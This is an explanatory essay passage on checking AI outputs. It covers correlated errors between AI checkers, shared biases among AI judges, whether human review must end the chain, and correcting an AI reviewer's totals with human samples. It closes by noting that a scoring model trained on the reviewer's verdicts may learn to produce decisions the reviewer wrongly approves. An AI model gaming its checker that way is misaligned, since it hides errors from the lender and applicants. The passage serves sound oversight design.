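If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, they both miss the same 10%, and the second checker adds nothing.

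A weak but independent second checker can therefore be more useful than a strong one that makes many of the same mistakes as the first checker. Suppose a credit officer misses 40% of errors, independently of an AI checker that misses 10%. Together they miss 4%, while two such AI checkers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would miss 5.5%. These figures leave out the correct decisions that the officer overturns.

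AI judges tend to agree with one another. In Paulo and Belrose's test, Claude's scores correlated at 0.91 with those of QwQ, another language model, and at 0.84 with the human scores. The two models' scores still correlate at about 0.75 after controlling for the human scores. Part of this remaining correlation may come from noise in the human scores, which rested on only 10 to 20 questions per feature, so it doesn't directly measure shared errors. But it is a reason not to count two models' agreement as two independent confirmations. *DECODE* (2026), for example, collects three explanations of each feature and measures how far they agree, but three models may agree because they are right or because they learned from similar text.

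The lender can measure the overlap by planting 200 errors and recording which ones each checker misses. If each misses 20, both should miss about 2 of the same errors if their misses are independent, and about 11 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but giving the checkers different evidence is probably more effective. One could compare the figures with the payslip while the other changes an applicant's details to see how the model's output changes.

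### Must the checking end with people?

It may seem that no number of AI checkers can replace a person.

1. An AI checker can be wrong.
2. If a second AI system checks the first, it can be wrong too.
3. So the chain of checks has to end with something other than an AI system.
4. Only a person can end it.

One reply is that people make mistakes too, so a final human check doesn't guarantee a correct result. If the AI checker is more accurate than the person, always letting the person make the final decision may increase the number of errors.

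Another reply to step 4 is that a chain can end with a test whose answer is already known, such as whether an auditing agent finds a planted flaw. Chen, Wen and Kirchner consider their task comparatively safe to automate because they can measure whether a repair works with an objective benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. Human checks are most needed on tasks that are hard to supervise, but they are also least reliable there. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite the concern that automated research is more dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgment lets errors pass.

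Defenders of the argument can answer that somebody still has to decide what the test should measure. A benchmark for deception is useless if it measures politeness instead. The study's researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. This is a human check at the end of the chain, but it was done once per benchmark rather than once for each of the 1,601 methods.

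People also have special authority on only some questions. Their answers settle whether people can understand a description, but finding out whether the description is faithful to the model takes an experiment.

The argument therefore supports making people responsible for choosing the tests and checking that they measure the right thing, but it doesn't show that a person has to review every output.

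### Correcting an AI reviewer with a small human sample

People can also check how accurate an AI reviewer is and correct its totals. Suppose an AI reviewer examines 10,000 of the lender's decisions and flags 400 as wrong. Officers then thoroughly examine random samples of both the flagged and unflagged files, without seeing its verdicts.

| AI reviewer's verdict | Decisions | Officers check | Officers find wrong | Estimated errors in the group |
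|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 200 | 150 | 300 |
| Correct | 9,600 | 500 | 10 | 192 |

The lender's model has therefore made about 492 errors, not 400, and the AI reviewer has found about 61% of them. The estimated number of errors has a margin of error of about 120. If the officers had checked 700 files drawn from all 10,000 without the AI reviewer, the margin would have been about 160. They would have needed to check about 1,240 files to reduce it to 120.

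The same method works for grades:

corrected average = AI judge's average on all cases + average of (human grade − AI grade) on the sample

If an AI judge gives 10,000 explanations an average score of 7.8 out of 10, and people score a random sample of them 0.6 points lower on average than the judge does, the corrected average is 7.2.

Choosing carefully what people rate can make such checks much cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdsourced ratings to evaluate descriptions of neurons in image models. A computer chose which images people should rate, and a statistical method for combining their ratings cut the number needed per image to about a third. The paper reports that the two methods together cut the cost about 40-fold.

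A corrected total doesn't show which individual decisions were wrong. The lender knows that about 192 errors remain among the decisions that the AI reviewer approved, but the officers have found only ten of them. Small groups still need samples of their own, and errors that the officers overlook still go uncounted. The lender needs a new sample whenever it changes the scoring model or the AI reviewer. It needs new samples more often if it trains the scoring model on the AI reviewer's verdicts, because the model may then learn to produce decisions that the AI reviewer wrongly approves.
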